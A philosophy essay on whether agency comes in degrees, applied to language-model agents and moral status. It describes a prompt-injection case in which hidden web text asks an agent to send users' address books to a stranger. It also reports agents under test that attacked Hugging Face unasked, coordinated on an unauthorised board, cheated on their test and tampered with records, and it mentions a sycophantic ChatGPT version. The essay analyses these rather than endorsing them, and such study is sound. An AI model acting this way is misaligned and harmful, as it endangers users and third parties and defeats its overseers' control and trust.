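The accounts so far have treated agency as something a system either has or lacks. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, think agency comes in degrees. They start from the idea that something with a goal usually moves inside a larger structure that directs it, which they call a field. For example, a dung beetle rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, steering by polarised light in the sky. When experimenters put small shields over beetles' heads to hide the sky, the beetles could not find their way.

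On this view, a system has more agency the more of its direction comes from inside. A stone falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but it isn't an agent, because it controls no part of itself. Babcock and McShea also compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one out to sea, much as Aristotle's wind carries a man off, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. The second is an agent because her own wants direct her muscles. They think her wants are fields too, large patterns of activity in her brain that direct smaller parts within it. Systems with many levels nested inside one another can usually direct more of what they do.

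Babcock and McShea understand agency in a way that is compatible with determinism. In a deterministic world, someone who throws dice may determine how they land without controlling how they land. Babcock and McShea use a definition of control that Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, on which A controls B if changes in A reliably produce changes in B. They also don't require agents to be alive. On their view, a hurricane has a little agency because its rotation as a whole directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. By the same reasoning, a computer with many levels of control could have much more agency, regardless of who built it.

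Babcock and McShea claim that a bacterium has more agency when there is no sugar gradient to follow. It then wanders aimlessly, but everything directing it is internal. In a gradient, the sugar partly controls its movement. They know this sounds odd and welcome it, because they don't think more agency is always better. The wandering bacterium eventually starves, and an organism does best when its environment has some control over it.

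The claim is consistent, but it treats information as a kind of control. If someone tells a woman that the shop closes at eight and she leaves earlier as a result, then on Skinner's definition the speaker has controlled her a little. A map would then reduce a walker's agency, though most of us would say it helps her get where she wants to go. The no-controller reading has the same problem with persuasion.

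We can say that agency comes in degrees without accepting this. The light directs the beetle only because the beetle's own brain uses it to choose a heading, and the beetle goes round stones and through grass to stay on course. The light doesn't change to bring back a beetle that has strayed, as a boy who works a spider's legs with strings does when he pulls the spider back. If he lets go of four of its eight legs, the spider can do some of the walking itself, and its agency increases with every leg he releases.

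## Language-model agents: whose action is it?

When a boy moves a spider's legs with strings, we can count the strings. People influence language models mainly with words, so it is harder to say how much of a model's behaviour comes from those people. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Engineers turn it into what they call an agent by connecting it to software that carries out the commands it writes.

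*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how language-model agents usually work. Someone types a goal, such as finding a cheap train to Leeds. A controlling program sends the model the goal as text, along with a list of available tools and the results of any earlier steps. The model writes out some reasoning and names an action, such as a search. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until a stopping rule ends it. The paper calls the boundary between model and program a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body. Permissions, stored memories and rules about when to try again are on the program's side.

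Neither the model nor the program could find the train alone, because the model can't run a search and the program can't determine what to search for. Correcting a search that goes wrong also takes both, so the best candidate for the agent is the model and program together. List (2025) similarly argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that any free will here would belong to the whole system rather than the computer running it, just as free will belongs to a person rather than her brain.

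### Training, instructions, requests and planted text

The first influence on a model is its training. Developers have it predict huge amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers to reduce its errors, then usually adjust them again using people's judgments of its answers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) compares current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes "values" on them that they can't critically revise. But people who grew up under oppression still act. A woman brought up to believe that she must always obey her husband may never have been free to question this, yet she is the one who cooks his dinner. The comparison therefore supports the paper's claim that AI systems lack full autonomy better than it supports the claim that they are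 conduits.

Training also resembles Diana's control by design over Ernie, since developers set a system up and then leave it to respond to whatever it meets. But Diana foresaw everything Ernie would do, while developers are often surprised by what their systems do. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025) mentions a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after a change apparently meant to make it more agreeable made it sycophantic. OpenAI caused the flattery without intending it. On the no-controller reading of the origination condition, the flattery could therefore begin in ChatGPT, but the ordinary politeness that OpenAI did intend could not. It is hard to believe that whether a compliment is the system's own act depends on whether the developer intended it.

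A second influence is the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives as text before every conversation. A bookshop might tell its assistant to recommend only books in stock. An employer gives a new employee similar rules, but the employee remembers her life before the job and can resign. *Transforming Agency* compares a language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. Anyone who rewrote Leonard's notes overnight could send him to a different town the next morning, though he would still drive there himself. A developer who controls a model's instructions and stored memories has similar power over it.

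The developer can also make the controlling program refuse certain commands. If the model never issues one, the restriction goes unused, like Black waiting while Jones makes up his mind. But Black was ready to change Jones's decision, whereas the program only stops a command from taking effect, as a locked door stops someone who has decided to leave.

The user's request resembles persuasion, or what Aristotle had in mind when he said that we can do things through our friends. A friend who books a table for us has her own reasons for helping and could say no. A model can refuse too. Training produced both its helpfulness and its refusals, but that may not matter much, since a friend's kindness also has causes. How well the model assesses what we ask matters more. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) notes that language models may change their behaviour because of irrelevant features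 of a prompt. If a friend booked the table when our message contained a colon but not when it contained a dash, we would doubt that she was considering the request at all.

Finally, a third party can plant instructions in text the system will read, which engineers call prompt injection. Suppose a woman asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and a stranger has hidden an instruction on one hotel's website for AI systems to send him their users' address books. If the agent does so, it resembles an innocent agent in criminal law, like the wife who unknowingly handed her daughter a poisoned apple.

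The likeness fails because of how the instruction reaches the system. A man who receives a forged letter can tell that it is a letter, and he decides what to do about it. But search results and web pages enter the same stream of text as the user's request, so the stranger's sentence may work as if the user had typed it. If the agent compares the sentence with what the woman wants, but believes a false claim that she wrote it, the stranger has deceived it. If the agent would obey any command, he hardly needed to lie, and what he did is closer to planting a decision in it.

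### Do these systems act at all?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, which they define as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They think a bacterium has basic agency because it continually adjusts itself to survive. They argue that an AI system only pursues objectives that people have already fixed for it, and that a language model doesn't learn from its experiences as they happen.

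The point about objectives would also rule out the bacterium, which didn't choose survival as its goal either. And nobody wrote a language model's behaviour into it rule by rule. The point about learning is stronger, but it applies better to a model on its own than to one that receives the results of each step before taking the next. Leonard can still correct a wrong turn while he is driving, even though he can't learn from the mistake for next time.

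*Transforming Agency* reaches a similar conclusion by applying the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed for agency:

- Individuality: a language model doesn't produce or maintain itself. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text going in, the mathematical operations performed on it and the hardware underneath.
- Norms: nothing is at stake for the model if it fails, and the measure of error used in training came from outside. It can often find a mistake in its answer when someone asks, but doesn't notice the mistake otherwise.
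- Asymmetry: a prompt sets the model going, and it then rolls downhill to its next output. But its output also becomes part of its next input, and engineers can add memory, planning and tools. With these additions, it can partly reshape the slope.

For this reason, *Transforming Agency* says language models only partly fail the third condition. It calls them "interlocutor automata" and describes one as a library that talks.

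The first condition is the clearest obstacle, because people repair the servers and pay for the electricity no matter how good the model's answers get. But this matters only to someone who thinks an agent must maintain itself. The claim about unnoticed mistakes is less secure because it dates from 2024, and Chai and Railton describe newer "reasoning models" that do more computation before answering and use feedback from the outside world as they work.

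In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton prefer to describe each system by how far it has seven capacities, rather than draw a single line between agents and everything else. The first six are representing its surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing, planning and learning. The seventh is autonomy, which means using the other six more or less without outside control. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some claim to be an agent. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts work when the floor is dusty. A grain of sand may follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carries it.

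This approach avoids a fruitless argument about where agency begins, but "autonomy" can mean different things. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, uses it to mean starting actions without being prompted, so he gives a video recommendation system a low to moderate autonomy score, although he thinks it pursues its goal very effectively. Needing a prompt to start is different from needing guidance at each step. A plumber, for example, starts work only when a customer calls, but may then work all day without supervision.

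List thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He doesn't claim that any current system has free will.

We can check whether a mental state causally controls an action by asking whether the action would have happened without that state, and whether it would still have happened with that state in slightly different circumstances. When a committee member votes for a proposal, her intention passes both tests. If she had not intended to vote yes, she would have kept her arm down, but she would still have raised it if the room had been a little colder.

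List's second condition seems to exclude computers, since a program's exact state may guarantee what it does next. List replies that he thinks choice concerns the level at which we describe a system's beliefs and goals, and these may leave several actions open even when the state of every circuit leaves only one. Steward would presumably object that the state of the circuits has then already settled what will happen. List answers that the same would be true of people if their brains were deterministic.

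List attributes free will to something only when describing it as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than a simpler description would. This rules out thermostats and also a basic chess computer, which we can describe completely as a rule that takes each position to the next. List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. So in principle a machine doesn't become an agent just because we find it hard to understand, but we can be wrong about a complicated machine for a long time.

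He also considers the objection that a language model has no stable beliefs because it may give different answers to different users. He thinks this is largely an empirical question, since a model might predict text better if some of its internal states represented the world accurately. Ward surveyed the evidence on whether language models have goals, understand other minds and know about themselves, and found it mixed.

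None of List's conditions concerns where the system's goals came from, so the woman with the planted decision to buy milk could meet them all on her way to the shop. Formosa and colleagues treat the outside origin of an AI system's goals as a reason to deny that it acts. Much of the disagreement about language models therefore repeats the dispute over whether agency depends on control or on origination. If it depends on control, the same system can be an agent in one task and little more than a conduit in another.

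### Words that a person dictates

Suppose a man has an AI agent with an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He tells it to post the exact words "I dream of the sea", and it does.

The thought in the post is his, if it is anyone's. The system is like the woman with an earpiece who repeats a sentence about growing up in London. If it handles tasks such as finding the right page or trying again when the site is busy, it has some claim to be the agent of the posting, but none to be the author of the post. Formosa and colleagues contrast a remote-controlled car, which needs constant human input, with a self-driving car, which can find its own route. The system is like the remote-controlled car when it comes to the wording of the post.

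Suppose the man tells it to post whatever it likes once a day, and one morning it posts the same sentence. He didn't choose the words, so the system isn't passing on his thought. But people have often written about dreaming of the sea, and a program that has learned to continue human writing could produce the sentence without having dreamed of anything. The post was also partly prompted, since the man asked for daily posts and the developer's standing instructions may have told the system to sound wistful.

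Most real cases will probably fall in between. He might ask for something sad about water, or reject four drafts before accepting the fifth. Either way, he has chosen the subject or the mood and the system has chosen the words. Sorting posts into "human" and "AI" would hide this, just as asking who wrote a speech can hide that the politician wanted to attack a tax and an assistant thought of the joke.

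Readers can't tell from the sentence which of these happened. The picture test for facilitated communication suggests a way to find out. We could keep the man's instruction the same and change the discussion his agent is answering. If the agent posts the line about the sea in a discussion of parking fines, he probably dictated it. If it posts something about parking, the wording depends at least partly on what the system has read. We could then keep the discussion the same and change his instruction, to see how much the wording depends on him. For posts already public, we would need a record of what each owner typed.

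### A goal with the means left open

In one of Chai and Railton's examples, someone asks an AI agent to buy her a cinema ticket for a particular evening. Without further instructions, it looks up what is showing, reads reviews, considers films she has liked before and buys a ticket. The system is a conduit for her wish to go to the cinema, because that wish takes effect through it. But neither she nor anyone else decided that she would see this film at this time.

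We can apply List's two questions to the purchase. Suppose the system ranked a comedy above a thriller and bought a ticket for the comedy. If it had ranked the thriller higher, would it have bought a ticket for the thriller instead? And if the cinema's website had used a different layout, would the system still have bought the comedy ticket? A no to the second question would suggest that the ranking didn't control the purchase. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that small changes in how the controlling program presents information can change a model's behaviour considerably, so we can't assume the answer is yes.

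It also matters which part of the system makes a correction. An engineer may have written a rule that makes the program try a failed payment three times. Like a thermostat's rule, it does the same thing whatever caused the failure. If the model reads that the cinema has closed and looks for another one, the correction depends on what the customer wants. Both corrections happen inside the system, but only the second gives much reason to think the system is pursuing her goal.

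Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, argues that we should think of such cases as collaborations in which people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machine does. List replies that a system may be an agent while it is working and be inactive the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody has described to it.

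Nyholm's description fits some systems better than others. A passenger in a self-driving taxi starts the journey by naming the destination, but she doesn't supervise it. If a cyclist swerves in front of the taxi, the passenger has no time to approve the braking, and she may be looking at her phone. We wouldn't deny that a human driver steers because a passenger chose the destination, and her choice gives us no more reason to deny that the taxi does.

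People can also carry out a machine's plan. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that watch someone perform a task and tell her what to do next. If she is assembling a wardrobe and follows every instruction without wondering why, the glasses determine the order of the steps. But she still turns the screwdriver, and she can stop if an instruction would obviously split the wood. Like the person who speaks a chatbot's words, she can be a conduit for the plan and the agent of each step.

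### An attack nobody requested

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one at OpenAI had asked them to. The main independent evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened.

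The roughly 1,200 agents were meant to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised shared board. METR found that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents discovered a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with records. According to METR, the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

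If nobody decided that the agents should attack Hugging Face, they can't have been conduits for a person's decision to attack it, so the simplest comparison with a puppet fails. People still had a large part in what happened, since OpenAI trained the agents and gave them a scored test. But a teacher who sets an exam hasn't decided that a pupil should break into the office to see the marking scheme.

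Some of the agents may still have been conduits for others. With so many messages on the board, one agent could propose a plan and another could follow it as readily as a user's request. The second agent would then be carrying out the first agent's decision, if the first was capable of deciding anything. We would have to look at individual agents to find out, because a group can behave flexibly even if many of its members only do what they read.

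The absence of a human controller also doesn't show that any of the agents acted. We still have to find out whether anything else guided what happened. A faulty payroll program can pay every employee twice without anyone intending it, and we don't conclude that the program intended it. The electrical discharge that sent a woman out for milk involved no plan, and no one designed Block's accidental conversation machine.

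There is some evidence that the agents showed the kind of correction and selection that the control condition requires. They kept working on the same problem for days, whereas a faulty payroll program goes on making the same mistake. One agent concluded that another's activity was malicious and took no part, much as Sarah Stephens left the bottle of poison on the mantelpiece. This behavior is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model simply goes from a prompt to a reply. *Transforming Agency* could still say that the agents didn't maintain themselves or have anything of their own at stake.

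The evidence is limited because six days is a short time to study 1,200 agents, and METR reported that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Even genuine transcripts may mislead us. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that a model's written reasoning can be plausible without reflecting what produced its answer. People can also be wrong about where an answer came from, as when students in Wegner's experiments credited their partners with answers they had supplied themselves.

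We would learn more from an experiment than from the transcripts. If the agents attacked in order to understand the scoring, similar agents should be less inclined to attack when they are given the scoring rules. If they attack anyway, that explanation is probably wrong. This would be a version of Kenton and colleagues' policy-adaptation test, though the result would depend on whether we treated each agent or the whole group as the system.

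Even if the agents did act, they might not be to blame, and OpenAI still could be. List holds that moral responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought, which he thinks animals largely lack. A dog that gets through a hole in the fence and bites a neighbour has acted, but the neighbour can reasonably hold its owner responsible.

### Suffering without acting

A being that someone else wholly controls might still suffer. Suppose the woman whose every thought and movement comes from a controller has badly fitting shoes. She feels pain at each step as he walks her to the shop, even if the walk is entirely his action.

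Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If moral status depends on sentience, feeling pain is enough to make her a moral patient, meaning her interests count for her own sake. On this view, it doesn't matter whether she can do anything about the pain or whether it began in her. The controller may have produced the pain as deliberately as he produced the steps, but that gives us no reason to ignore it.

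Formosa and colleagues take a similar view, but they require consciousness rather than the capacity for pleasure and pain. A conscious being that never felt either might still notice that something had frustrated its interests, and they think this could be enough to make it a moral patient. Their example of a moral patient that isn't a moral agent is a bear that steals food from campers. Nobody can properly blame the bear, but it would be wrong to torture it for fun. They also suggest that a future machine without consciousness might be the reverse, able to weigh moral considerations well enough to be a limited moral agent but with no interests that we could wrong it by ignoring.

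Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, defends an agency-based account. He claims that all and only beings capable of intentional action have moral status. This appears to leave out any creature that can suffer but not act. Wilcox replies that there are no such creatures, because sentience and agency always go together. His argument that sentient beings are agents runs roughly as follows:

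1. A sentient being can have pleasant or unpleasant feelings.
2. On the most common theories of sensory pleasure, such feelings come from satisfying or frustrating a desire for something for its own sake. A grower who tastes a cherry only to see whether the crop is ripe gets no pleasure from satisfying that desire.
3. A being with desires can represent things, so it can probably also have beliefs, or simpler states that do the same job.
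4. A desire and a suitable belief together form a motivating reason, and a being that can have motivating reasons can act intentionally.

The woman in the painful shoes is a difficult case for the last step. If she wants to take them off and believes that undoing the laces would help, she has the right kind of reason, but the controller stops her from acting on it. If she could act as soon as his device broke, she has the capacity for agency, and Wilcox can count her as a moral patient. But she might have lost that capacity after a lifetime of control, and her feet would still hurt just as much.

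Wilcox mentions a similar case, Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers, who have feelings and desires about the weather but no ability to act on them. He says they don't threaten his view because sentient beings always seem to have some desires that do motivate them, such as those for food, water and an undamaged body. This may be true of every animal we know, but it doesn't show that a being without such desires, or without any way to act on them, couldn't suffer. Wilcox could say that having a motivating reason is enough for agency even if the being can never act on it. That would protect the woman, but "agency" would then mean something much weaker than the ability to guide what one does.

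The claim that every agent is sentient is also doubtful. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that intentional action requires only beliefs, desires and intentions, and that none of these has to feel like anything. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so pack her passport for a trip to Zurich, without any special feeling about it. She can also want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without the desire feeling like anything. Semler accepts that pleasure-based theories of desire would connect desire to experience, but objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the desire and the pleasure must be different things.

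If Semler is right, an AI agent could act without being able to suffer. It would then have no moral status on a sentience-based account, while Wilcox's account would have to give it some or add a requirement of sentience. The sentience-based answer seems better, since it is hard to see how we could wrong something if nothing that happened to it could matter to it. List also says that a system could have free will without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything.

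Agency may still affect what we owe to a being with moral status. Natalie Thomas, whose view Wilcox discusses, thinks that sentience and self-awareness give animals moral status, and that their capacity to act gives them a further claim to certain freedoms. This fits the woman's case. The controller wrongs her by hurting her feet, whether or not she can act. If she can, he also wrongs her by keeping her from deciding where to go. Ward likewise says that if AI systems one day count as persons, trying to control them and align them with human aims might be ethically untenable.

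Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences, but add that we understand very little about what experience is or what produces it. METR's evidence about Hugging Face doesn't help with this, because it concerns what the agents did. A system's own answer about whether it is suffering would be poor evidence. A model that has learned from human writing may describe pain without feeling any, and developers could train a model that did feel pain to say it was fine. Similarly, the woman's controller could make her tell the shopkeeper that her new shoes are comfortable even if they hurt.
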